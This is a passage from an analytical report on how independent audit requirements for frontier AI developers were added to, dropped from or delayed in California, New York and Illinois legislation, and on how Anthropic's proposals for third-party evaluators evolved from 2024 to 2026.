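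The heading of print B shows that legislators amended the bill twice, first while it was before the Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology and then while it was before the Committee on Codes. They probably removed the audit requirement in the second round, judging by a description of the RAISE Act that staff at California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July 2025. The staff described a bill with audits, whistleblower protections and fines of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for repeat offences. This matches neither the original bill, which had audits and whistleblower protections but set fines as a percentage of computing costs, nor print B, which has the fixed fines but no audits or whistleblower protections. The staff's footnote links to print A, the version in between, so they were probably describing a bill that New York had already replaced.

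Neither New York text states a reason for the cut.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the condition that legislators would then bring it closer to California's law through a follow-up law, known in New York as a chapter amendment, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the whole article that print B had created. The new article has sections on transparency, reporting, disclosure by large developers and rulemaking, but no section heading mentions an audit. Its opening statement that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care matches one in SB 53 almost word for word.

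### What the governor's experts recommended

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report did not endorse any particular bill, but it called third-party risk assessment "essential". It argued that companies can only disclose what they know, and that developers alone cannot fully understand such a new and fast-moving technology.

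The experts gave three advantages of outside assessment. Thousands of people are willing to look for faults, far more than any company could employ. They have more varied backgrounds than a developer's staff, so they may notice harms the staff would miss. Outsiders can also be independent, provided they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

An auditor hired by the company would supply little of this. The experts distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors", and a firm working for a developer under contract looks a lot like the latter. It would also send a small team rather than thousands of people. The report therefore makes a strong case for giving independent researchers access to models but a weaker one for the kind of audit that all three bills proposed, although supporters of SB 53's audit clause relied on the report.

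The experts also recorded doubts that the public raised when asked to comment on a draft in March 2025. Commenters said that outside evaluation was immature, that it lacked standards and a developed science of measurement, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. The California committee that added audits to SB 53 gave the same doubts as reasons to start the audits late.

### SB 53 gains an audit for 2030

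Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower than SB 1047. It would make developers publish their safety protocols without prescribing what the protocols had to contain. The version of 8 July 2025 did not require audits. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote a letter with its allies listing four of the expert report's recommendations that SB 53 would implement, and audits were not among the four.

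The Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added them. Wiener agreed to the amendments, and the committee approved the bill 9 to 0 on 16 July, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). FastDemocracy, a legislation tracker, shows that the Assembly amended the text the next day.

Under the new clause, a large developer had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would answer two questions:

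- Had the developer substantially complied with its own safety protocol over the past year, and if not, where had it failed?
- Were any parts of the protocol too unclear for the auditor to tell?

The second question was about promises too vague to break. SB 53 would have required the auditor to point these out, whereas an auditor who looked only for breaches would have missed them.

But the audit would not have covered how good the protocol was. The committee's staff wrote that it was in the public interest to have auditors who could judge whether developers were using appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk. The clause they drafted did not require auditors to make that judgment. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have measured companies against a legal standard of reasonable safety, whereas SB 53 would have measured each company against its own protocol.

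The clause was fairly strong in other respects. The developer had to show the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the act, plus anything else the auditor reasonably needed. The audit team had to include someone with expertise in corporate compliance and someone with technical expertise in the safety of these models.

The public would have seen very little of the audit findings. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the auditor would have sent the attorney general a "high-level summary" within 30 days. California's public records law would not have applied to the summaries. The attorney general would have published only a yearly report with the companies' names removed. Because there are so few large developers, readers might have guessed which company had a serious failing, but they could not have been sure.

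An auditor who broke the rules faced a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, about 3% of the $300,000 price that Brundage and colleagues give for their cheapest audit. An audit firm that hoped to keep a large client would have had more to fear from losing the next contract than from the fine.

### Why 2030

The committee's staff called the delay a "four-year runway" for the young auditing industry. They also thought the state should help create markets that serve the public when businesses would not do so on their own. By this reasoning, even a distant fixed date is useful, because auditing firms can hire and train people knowing they will have customers.

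The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave another reason for requiring audits at all, mistakenly saying that New York had just passed an audit requirement. The text New York passed does not contain one.

The four-year delay is hard to justify from what the committee wrote. The staff did not estimate how many auditors California would need. It might have needed only a few, since there were few large developers and each needed one audit a year. The work was not especially advanced either, since accounting firms could have done much of it.

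SB 53 also did not require any agency to use the four years before audits began to write auditing standards, certify auditors or report on whether the industry was growing. California could therefore have reached 2030 with the same shortage of standards that had justified the delay. SB 1047 had assigned the standards to an agency and set a much earlier date for audits.

An early deadline can fill a new profession with auditors who only complete checklists, and the staff could not have known in July 2025 how quickly outside evaluation would develop. But they could have set an earlier date for simple audits and a later one for deeper audits, or required a progress review in 2028. Their own argument implies that a state should require audits before a disaster happens.

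### What companies and trade groups objected to

The letters about SB 53 are a poor guide to what industry thought of the audit clause. Those printed in the July analysis are about the 8 July version, which had no audit clause, and those in the September analysis are about a version that no longer had one.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill in July. It argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, that planning for speculative misuse would take time away from dealing with real harms, and that detailed public reports would help rivals and attackers. It also objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, but the July version had no such threshold.

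The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups wanted the bill amended. They thought it should cover risky models instead of large developers, and they disliked the attorney general's power to change who was covered. They also objected to the level of detail in the published protocols, writing that describing cybersecurity measures online was almost like a bank posting a plan of its security cameras.

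That last objection is about publication, so it would not apply to an audit in the same way. An auditor can review a developer's security measures in confidence and tell the public only whether they work. A developer worried about leaks might still prefer to show them to nobody, but SB 53's audit summaries would have revealed far less than the documents the bill already required companies to publish.

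By September the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet had written again. They thanked Wiener for recent improvements but wanted clearer limits on a developer's responsibility when somebody else modifies its model. They also objected to the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, considered a $1 million fine too high for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The passages that the committee printed do not mention audits.

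Anthropic supported SB 53 in September. Its letter said the bill put the principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, without the prescriptive technical mandates of the year before. In July, the committee had used the same phrase to argue for independent audits. Disclosure lets outsiders compare a company's statements with each other and with its public conduct, but it doesn't let them inspect the records behind those statements. Anthropic was writing about the bill as it then stood, so its letter shows that the company was willing to support a law without audits, but not whether it wanted the audit clause removed.

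The September analysis does not list OpenAI, Google or Meta among the bill's registered supporters or opponents. The companies may have left the matter to their trade associations.

### The September removal

The Assembly amended SB 53 on 2 September and again on 5 September, and one of those two rounds of amendments removed the audit clause. The changes were so large that the bill went back to Bauer-Kahan's committee for a second hearing on 11 September. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows that she allowed two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each.

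The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) states that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The first of the thirteen changes it lists is the removal of the audits, but it does not say who objected to them or why. Wiener's statement in the same document describes what the bill would do and does not mention the audits.

If opponents were concerned about a shortage of auditors, removing the clause was an odd response, because the committee had chosen 2030 to address that shortage. A later date or an added condition would have met the concern while keeping the audit requirement. Opponents may have had other reasons, such as cost or confidentiality, or they may have traded the clause for something else in the final negotiations. The record does not show which explanation is right.

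Other changes weakened even the outside checks that companies chose to have. The July text would have required a developer to disclose how much access an outside evaluator had before a model's release, whether the evaluator was independent, and what limits the developer had placed on the evaluator's work or public comments about it. The final text requires the developer to summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

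If an evaluator had three days with a model under a contract that forbade publishing the results, the July text would have required the company to disclose both the length of access and the publication ban. Under the law as passed, the company could probably report that an evaluator had tested the model and leave out the contract.

The July text would also have barred developers from using contracts to prevent outside firms from reporting a catastrophic risk to the attorney general. The September changes removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and the committee's staff noted that the protections therefore did not cover red-teamers or auditors. The exclusion mattered more once the law no longer required any audit, because outsiders would then be involved only if the company chose to bring them in.

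Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). California addressed auditors again in new legislation in 2026, and Illinois passed a law requiring audits from 2028.

| Bill | Audit start date while the clause was in the text | Start date in the final text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | Governor vetoed the bill |
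| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Ninetieth day after the act became law, from introduction in March 2025 | None | Legislature cut the clause before passage in June 2025; governor signed the act in December |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 1 January 2030, added in July 2025 | None | Assembly cut the clause in September 2025; governor signed the bill that month |

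## Illinois: annual audits required from 2028

Illinois kept the audit requirement that legislators in California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A law firm's briefing, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls this a first. (The briefing dates the signing to 7 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives 6 July, which fits a report by Capitol News Illinois that Pritzker signed on a Monday.)

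The act covers essentially the same companies as SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers need a safety framework and an audit.

### What the auditor has to decide

The auditor's main task is to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act. In the final text from the Illinois General Assembly, that section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so the auditor would spend much of the audit comparing the company's conduct with its own framework. The auditor also has to check compliance with Section 10's other rules, which require a transparency report with each new model and regular reports to the state summarizing the risks from internal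 use, and forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The ban on misleading statements could extend the audit beyond whether a company followed its framework. Suppose a company announces that its new model gives no expert-level help with biological weapons, although its own tests found that it does. Even if the company followed its framework exactly, the announcement would breach Section 10 unless it was reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor who read the test logs ought to report the breach.

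Another law firm's summary, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, overstates the audit's scope by saying that the auditor checks compliance with "the Illinois law". The auditor can leave out the rules on reporting incidents within 72 hours and on protecting whistleblowers, because they are in sections the audit requirement doesn't cover. The drafters may have intended a wider audit, since a later section on equivalent federal laws refers to audits of incident reporting as if the act already required them.

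The auditor must also describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have enough power to do the job. The report must list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods they used and the information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

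The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), an earlier version of the bill that State Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 11 May, called for a list of any instances of noncompliance that the auditor identified. The final wording lets the auditor omit a breach that made no real difference, which might include staff signing off a safety test two days late. This keeps minor breaches out of the report, but it lets an auditor whom the company pays decide which breaches are minor.

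### Who may audit, and with what access

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. No state body licenses auditors or approves the choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify if it has hired or contracted with such specialists before. The May draft required only that audits follow best practices.

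The final act also has rules on independence, which the first draft lacked. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. A developer therefore couldn't hire an auditor that owns its shares. But the rules may not stop an auditor from also selling consulting services to a company it audits, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron, because the act doesn't define "financial interest" and expressly lets developers pay auditors for their services. The act also doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, or how much of the auditor's income can come from one client.

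The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict taking notes, making copies, and removing or keeping materials.

These restrictions make sense for documents that describe how to defeat a safeguard, but they could also make the auditor's work hard to check. An auditor who had kept no notes or copies would struggle to show the basis for a favourable report if someone later challenged it. The act does not guarantee the auditor a minimum set of working papers.

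It also doesn't mention testing the model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that reasonably necessary access covers both, but a developer could reply that the act's word "materials" suggests documents. Even AAL-1, the lowest level on Brundage and colleagues' scale, includes querying several versions of a model and some interviews. An Illinois auditor might see more paperwork than AAL-1 requires without ever getting access to the model.

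### Who sees the report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the whole report on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. This is far more open than the clause California considered for SB 53, which would have given the public only a yearly report without company names.

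The developer may remove information as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself.

State officials have no clear right to the full report. They can request access to it, but the company may redact their copy for the same reasons as the public one. The 11 May version would have let the company withhold from them only what federal law required it to withhold. Edly-Allen's next version, filed eight days later, allowed the broader redactions.

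This weakens enforcement, because the attorney general would have to judge whether a redaction was necessary without seeing the redacted text. The act does exempt unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. The audit clause doesn't let officials demand an unredacted report, but they might get one voluntarily or in a lawsuit.

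The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as "a frontier model" is deployed, plus five years. If that means the model covered by the audit, a developer that withdraws the model on 30 June 2031 could destroy the report after 30 June 2036. If it means any frontier model, a developer that always has one deployed could never destroy the report.

A developer that fails to have the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue. It is also roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit costs, so a company could skip its first thorough audit and lose little money. Skipping a second one would cost more, and the bad publicity might matter more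 than either fine. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

A company can avoid the Illinois requirements by following an equivalent federal law that the state agency has designated. That law must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a federal disclosure law without audits wouldn't qualify. Congress could still override the state act altogether.

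### When each duty starts

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The text gives a 2028 start date to only two duties, the framework and the audit. Latham & Watkins, which refers to "certain obligations" beginning in 2028, is therefore closer to the text than Greenberg Traurig, which writes that "many" substantive obligations begin that year.

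The other main duties begin when the act takes effect in 2027. They include transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, whistleblower protections and the ban on misleading statements. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement listing their owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

A few of the 2027 duties depend on the company already having a framework. For example, a large developer's transparency report has to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, a year before Illinois requires it to have a framework. This should cause little trouble, because SB 53 has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026. It is less clear whether Illinois could fine a company in 2027 for breaking a framework it already had. The penalty clause has no separate start date, but the duty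 to comply with a framework begins in 2028, so a company would have a good defence.

A company's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. If a company earned $600 million in 2027 and starts its first training run above 10^26 operations on 15 March 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer that day, and its audit duty starts 90 days later, on 13 June. The framework duty has no grace period, so on a literal reading the company needs a framework on 15 March.

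| When the company first qualifies | Framework duty starts | Audit duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| On or before 3 October 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| 15 November 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 13 February 2028 |
| 1 January 2028, because its 2027 revenue passed $500 million | 1 January 2028 | 31 March 2028 |
| 15 March 2028 | 15 March 2028 | 13 June 2028 |

The first published audit could come well after these dates. The act requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor, but it sets no deadline for the finished report and does not define the period the audit must cover. On a lenient reading, a company could hire its auditor in December 2028, receive the report in June 2029 and publish it in July. On a strict reading, it would need to hire one on the first day of 2028. That auditor would have little to check at first, because the Illinois framework duty would have begun the same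 day.

### How 2027 became 2028

SB 315 dates from January 2025 but made no progress between April 2025 and May 2026. Edly-Allen's amendment of 11 May replaced the text with an AI safety bill. Audits would have started on 1 January 2027, or 90 days after a company qualified if that was later. The framework had no separate start date, so it would also have started when the act took effect on 1 January 2027. A Senate committee recommended the amendment by 13 votes to 0.

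On 19 May, Edly-Allen filed a second replacement text, also titled *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). It moved both the framework and the audits to 2028 and added the rules on competence, independence and confidentiality. The committee again voted 13 to 0 the next day, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May.

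*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026), a Capitol News Illinois report, is the best public account of who influenced these changes. The amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state emergency management agency and Secure AI, a non-profit that supports AI regulation. Schweikert connects those concerns with the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. She mentions the move from 2027 to 2028 separately and attributes it only to "lawmakers". Any of the four may have asked for more time, but she does not report that any of them did.

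Neither the amendment nor the final act gives a reason for the new date. Lawmakers may have postponed both the audits and the framework duty to give companies or the state agency more time to prepare, though this is a guess. A shortage of auditors doesn't fully explain the change, because lawmakers could have postponed only the audits and left the framework duty in 2027. That would also have given the first auditors a year of conduct to examine.

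When the bill became law, Edly-Allen said it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. That is an argument for starting early, but she had filed the amendment that added the year. Still, Illinois left just under 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audit duty, whereas California's proposed clause in SB 53 would have left more than four years.

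### Auditors, standards and the companies' support

Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, thought some firms could already do the audits. He told Schweikert that he had spoken with House legal staff and that a working group of lawmakers had looked into the question. They found that a growing number of "small boutique firms", as well as large international accounting firms, had the necessary capabilities, so they were comfortable keeping the requirement.

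If Didech was right in May 2026, a shortage of auditors was a weak reason to wait until 2028. But he was explaining why the audits stayed in the bill, and he did not say how many firms could start at once or which of them knew how to test a frontier model. His claim is fairly plausible for the audit Illinois requires, because checking test logs, sign-offs and published statements is familiar work for accountants, and the competence rule requires them to bring in specialists for the rest.

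Ninia Linero of TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, told a committee on 20 May that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety "without established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails". Other trade groups had also called the audit requirement premature.

Linero's objection is partly right. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI. Auditors might also disagree about what counts as "substantial" compliance or a "material" deviation. The act doesn't require any agency to write standards or certify auditors before 2028, so TechNet could still have the same objection when audits begin.

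But an auditor does not need a national standard to check whether a company kept its promises. If a company's framework requires two executives to approve every release, the auditor can look for two signatures. TechNet's objection would be much stronger against a law that required auditors to judge whether a model was safe enough. Illinois avoided most of that subjectivity by letting each company write its own criteria.

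Schweikert reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout its passage. After the House vote, Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, praised its "enforceable accountability" and hoped that other states and the federal government would build on it. By then the bill had a fixed start date and fines, which counts against the idea that developers only endorse audits that have no date.

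The companies' support is weaker evidence about a 2027 start. If "throughout" includes the week when the bill had audits starting in 2027, both companies were willing to back a bill with the earlier date. But they may have expected the date to change, and Anthropic had concerns that the later amendments addressed. Schweikert does not report what either company thought of the delay.

### When the company writes the criteria

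Suppose two developers each release a model with a filter that blocks 97% of requests for help with biological weapons. One had promised in its framework to reach 99% before release, and the other had promised "appropriate safeguards". The auditor should report a material deviation at the first company, and the attorney general could seek a fine. The second company would probably get a clean report, although its model is just as easy to misuse.

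The act does little to prevent this. A framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but the act sets no minimum for any of them. A company must explain how, before releasing a model, it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate. The auditor can check that this review took place but does not have to say whether the safeguards were adequate.

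A developer can also weaken a promise that it expects to break. If it expects to miss its 99% target in May, it could lower the target to 95% in April. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The auditor could check that it had done so, but would not need to assess whether the justification was convincing. Journalists, customers and rival companies might notice the lower target, which gives developers some reason not to weaken their frameworks, but the threat of a fine also encourages them to keep their promises vague from the start.

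There is a reasonable case for letting companies write the criteria anyway. A legislature that put a 99% target into law would need to specify which requests count and how to measure the result, and new methods of attack could soon make the figure meaningless. Companies know their own systems and can revise a framework faster than lawmakers can amend a statute. An audit would then at least make their promises more reliable, provided the promises are specific enough to test.

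Unlike California's abandoned clause, the Illinois act does not require auditors to point out promises too vague to check. An auditor could still raise the problem when recommending improvements or describing the methods used. The state agency can recommend changes to the act in its yearly reports. The first is due by 1 January 2029, when some developers may not yet have published an audit.

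## Anthropic's policy proposals, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the Illinois law, but it has not always asked legislators for outside checks. In 2024 it wanted third-party testing but did not say when it should begin. In July 2025 it proposed rules with no outside check, and in June 2026 it asked for an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment.

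### Practice runs before a legal duty

The first detailed plan was Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*, a blog post published on 25 March 2024. The company argued that its own safety tests were not enough because they relied on a private company's decisions about itself. It wanted all frontier developers to face tests that the public could trust.

The testing would have two stages. Companies would first run fast automated tests, designed to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. If those tests found a possible problem, experts would examine the system more thoroughly. Trusted third parties would run tests and audit the companies' own testing procedures. These third parties could be private firms, universities or government agencies, with governments handling some national security tests themselves.

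Anthropic proposed starting with practice runs, sometimes under third-party oversight, to find out whether the tests worked and whether an outsider could validate them, while governments increased funding for the agencies that would oversee testing. The company expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement "ultimately", but gave no date. It thought nobody yet knew which tests would be appropriate, and that the way to learn was to try some. An easy test might not measure safety, and an accurate but expensive one might favour rich companies.

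This postponement is conditional, but the condition is vague because Anthropic did not say what would count as a successful practice run or who would decide. A year earlier, Anthropic (2023) had suggested a similar order, advising the US government to fund research, set a risk threshold and only then require evaluations against it.

Anthropic's next post, *The case for targeted regulation* (31 October 2024), was more urgent than the previous one but less specific about the role of outsiders. Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months, by the end of April 2026. It noted that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether a company was following its safety framework. It therefore proposed requiring companies to publish their frameworks and risk evaluations, with "some mechanism to verify the accuracy of these statements".

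Anthropic did not say whether that mechanism would be an auditor, a regulator or something else. The eighteen months applied to government action in general, so Anthropic endorsed verification without giving a date for it. In the same post, the company said it was positive overall about SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that would have required yearly audits from 2026.

### Self-certification in 2025

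Anthropic's two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* of July 2025 would require large developers to publish a safety framework, release a system card with each new model and certify their own compliance. It does not include an audit, so no outsider would inspect the records behind the certification. Lying about compliance would be illegal, and an attorney general could seek fines for material violations, but the company would have 30 days to correct a violation.

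Anthropic explained its preference for light rules in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, published on 7 July 2025. It argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It said agreement on safety standards and evaluation methods might take "months to years", and proposed disclosure as an interim step.

That is a good reason not to write a particular virology test into a statute, but a much weaker reason to leave out a compliance audit. If the company replaced an outdated test in its framework in May, the auditor would check whether it used the new one from then on. Nine days after Anthropic's post, a California committee added an audit of this kind to SB 53, although only from 2030.

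Anthropic was not opposed to outside testing in practice. In its response to the draft of California's expert report, the company said it already used third-party testing to supplement its own. The following December, it repeated the main points of its federal proposal and again did not include an audit.

The 2025 proposal neither endorses an audit nor delays one, so it fits none of the three forms of postponement. It was also a step back from October 2024, because it now relied mainly on companies to certify their own statements, with fines and whistleblowers to deter lying.

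### An evaluator within six months

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company had asked for so little and now wanted more. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it could see that serious dangers might come, but not what form they would take or how best to test for them. Laws written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He wrote that disclosure rules were not enough, but "they have felt like all that was possible".

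Amodei changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei now compared frontier models to aircraft. He wanted compulsory testing and auditing, and he wanted the government to have the power to block models that failed.

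Anthropic (2026) set out a detailed version in its *Advanced AI Framework*, writing that "self-assessment is not enough" and that a mature evaluation ecosystem did not yet exist. The framework would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the figure in the state laws, and who have either more than $500 million in yearly revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development.

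Each of these companies would have six months from enactment to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. If Illinois had used the same rule, its audit duty would have begun by 6 January 2027 instead of in 2028. "Regularly" is undefined, but developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, so reviewing each report would be a natural schedule.

The evaluator would examine the models, gather information about safeguards and give its own assessment of four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. It would get the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the company's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. This is roughly AAL-1 access, but without a clear right to other internal documents. The proposal also does not expressly require developers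 to provide a version of the model without its safeguards.

The evaluator, rather than the developer, would publish the review, and would have to state whether the risk report was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether it disagreed with any key claim, especially about the overall level of risk. Anthropic also proposed a demanding test for redactions, which only someone who has read both the public and unredacted versions can check: a reader of the public version should be able to reach a conclusion about the risk similar to that of someone who has seen everything.

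Evaluators could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information. Otherwise they would generally be free to publish what they liked, including complaints about how the company had treated them during the review, for example that it gave them only three days with a model and evasive answers.

Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would judge the remaining risk, which the Illinois auditor need not do. The company itself would certify each year that it had followed its framework. If managers released a model before the required tests were finished, the evaluator might not find out unless the missing tests affected the risk report. A compliance audit like the one in Illinois would check for such violations, but neither text requires both a compliance audit and an outside judgment of the remaining risk.

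### An opinion before a certificate

Anthropic deals with the lack of standards by asking evaluators for an opinion instead of a certificate. An evaluator can't certify that a biological-weapons filter is safe without an agreed pass mark and method of measurement, but needs only evidence and an argument to disagree with a risk report. If the developer reports that the filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, an evaluator who gets nine out of 300 past it can publish the result, describe the requests and explain why 97% is too low. Other experts can then dispute the method, which may help the field agree on a standard.

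A company could look for the evaluator with the most generous opinion, a problem Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic's basic test of independence requires that the evaluator have no financial interest in the developer and that its reviewers have no major conflicts of interest. Evaluators would also certify their independence, which might include disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment.

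The stronger protections are suggestions. Government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. This would take the choice away from the developer, but new evaluators would at first have no published reviews for agencies to rate. A common industry fund could pay evaluators, much as Koivula and Tlaie proposed. Anthropic also suggested direct government funding and a waiting period before evaluators and developers hire each other's staff. Until a government adopts one of these ideas, the developer could presumably choose and pay its own evaluator.

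Three larger matters have no date. Anthropic recommends "exploring" a licensing system for evaluators, which is much weaker than requiring one. Amodei's essay was firmer, since he wanted the evaluations done by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. In the framework, a government agency could "eventually" supplement or even replace the private evaluators.

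The third open question is how to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic lists fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It leaves open whether an agency could impose these measures itself or would have to go to court, and it allows governments to start with a lighter approach.

One of its options would make the evaluator very powerful. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own view of the risk. If neither found such a risk, the agency would need other grounds to act, for example that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little access. Leaving licensing for later is riskier than it looks under this option, because the government would depend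 on unlicensed evaluators.

Anthropic's proposal would postpone the evaluator duty by only six months. But those months begin only when a legislature passes the law, and a company gives up little by proposing a short deadline while Congress is doing nothing. Quartz reported in June that President Trump had instead ordered a voluntary arrangement for giving the government access to models before release.

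### From framework to draft bill

In October 2026 the press reported on a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically examine developers and their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, which relied on reporting by Politico. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic propone una legge sulla sicurezza dell'AI*. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal court to halt the model. Neither outlet gives a start date for the evaluations.

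Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* called the payment rule a conflict of interest. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that developers could write and loosen their own safety criteria, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). But it praised the access evaluators would get. Exame also reports that the bill would have replaced some state requirements on outside evaluation. Depending on the final wording, it might have cancelled the Illinois audits before the first one began.

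Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. In the statement, which thezvi reprinted, he promised to revise the section on state law so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He also said the company was still working on requirements for evaluators and ways to prevent evaluator shopping. Four months after the framework, its ideas on evaluator shopping had not become legislative text.

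On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, which Stanton expected to improve the chances of a law (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, and other evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The plan now included licensing, which Anthropic had only wanted to explore in June.

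Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Amodei calling the principles "an early outline". Neither that article nor InfoCom mentions a start date for the tests. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better.

| Document | What outsiders would do | From when | Form of postponement |
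|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 post | Test models and audit companies' testing | "Ultimately", after practice runs | Conditional |
| October 2024 post | Possibly verify companies' statements; the mechanism is unspecified | No date | Undated endorsement |
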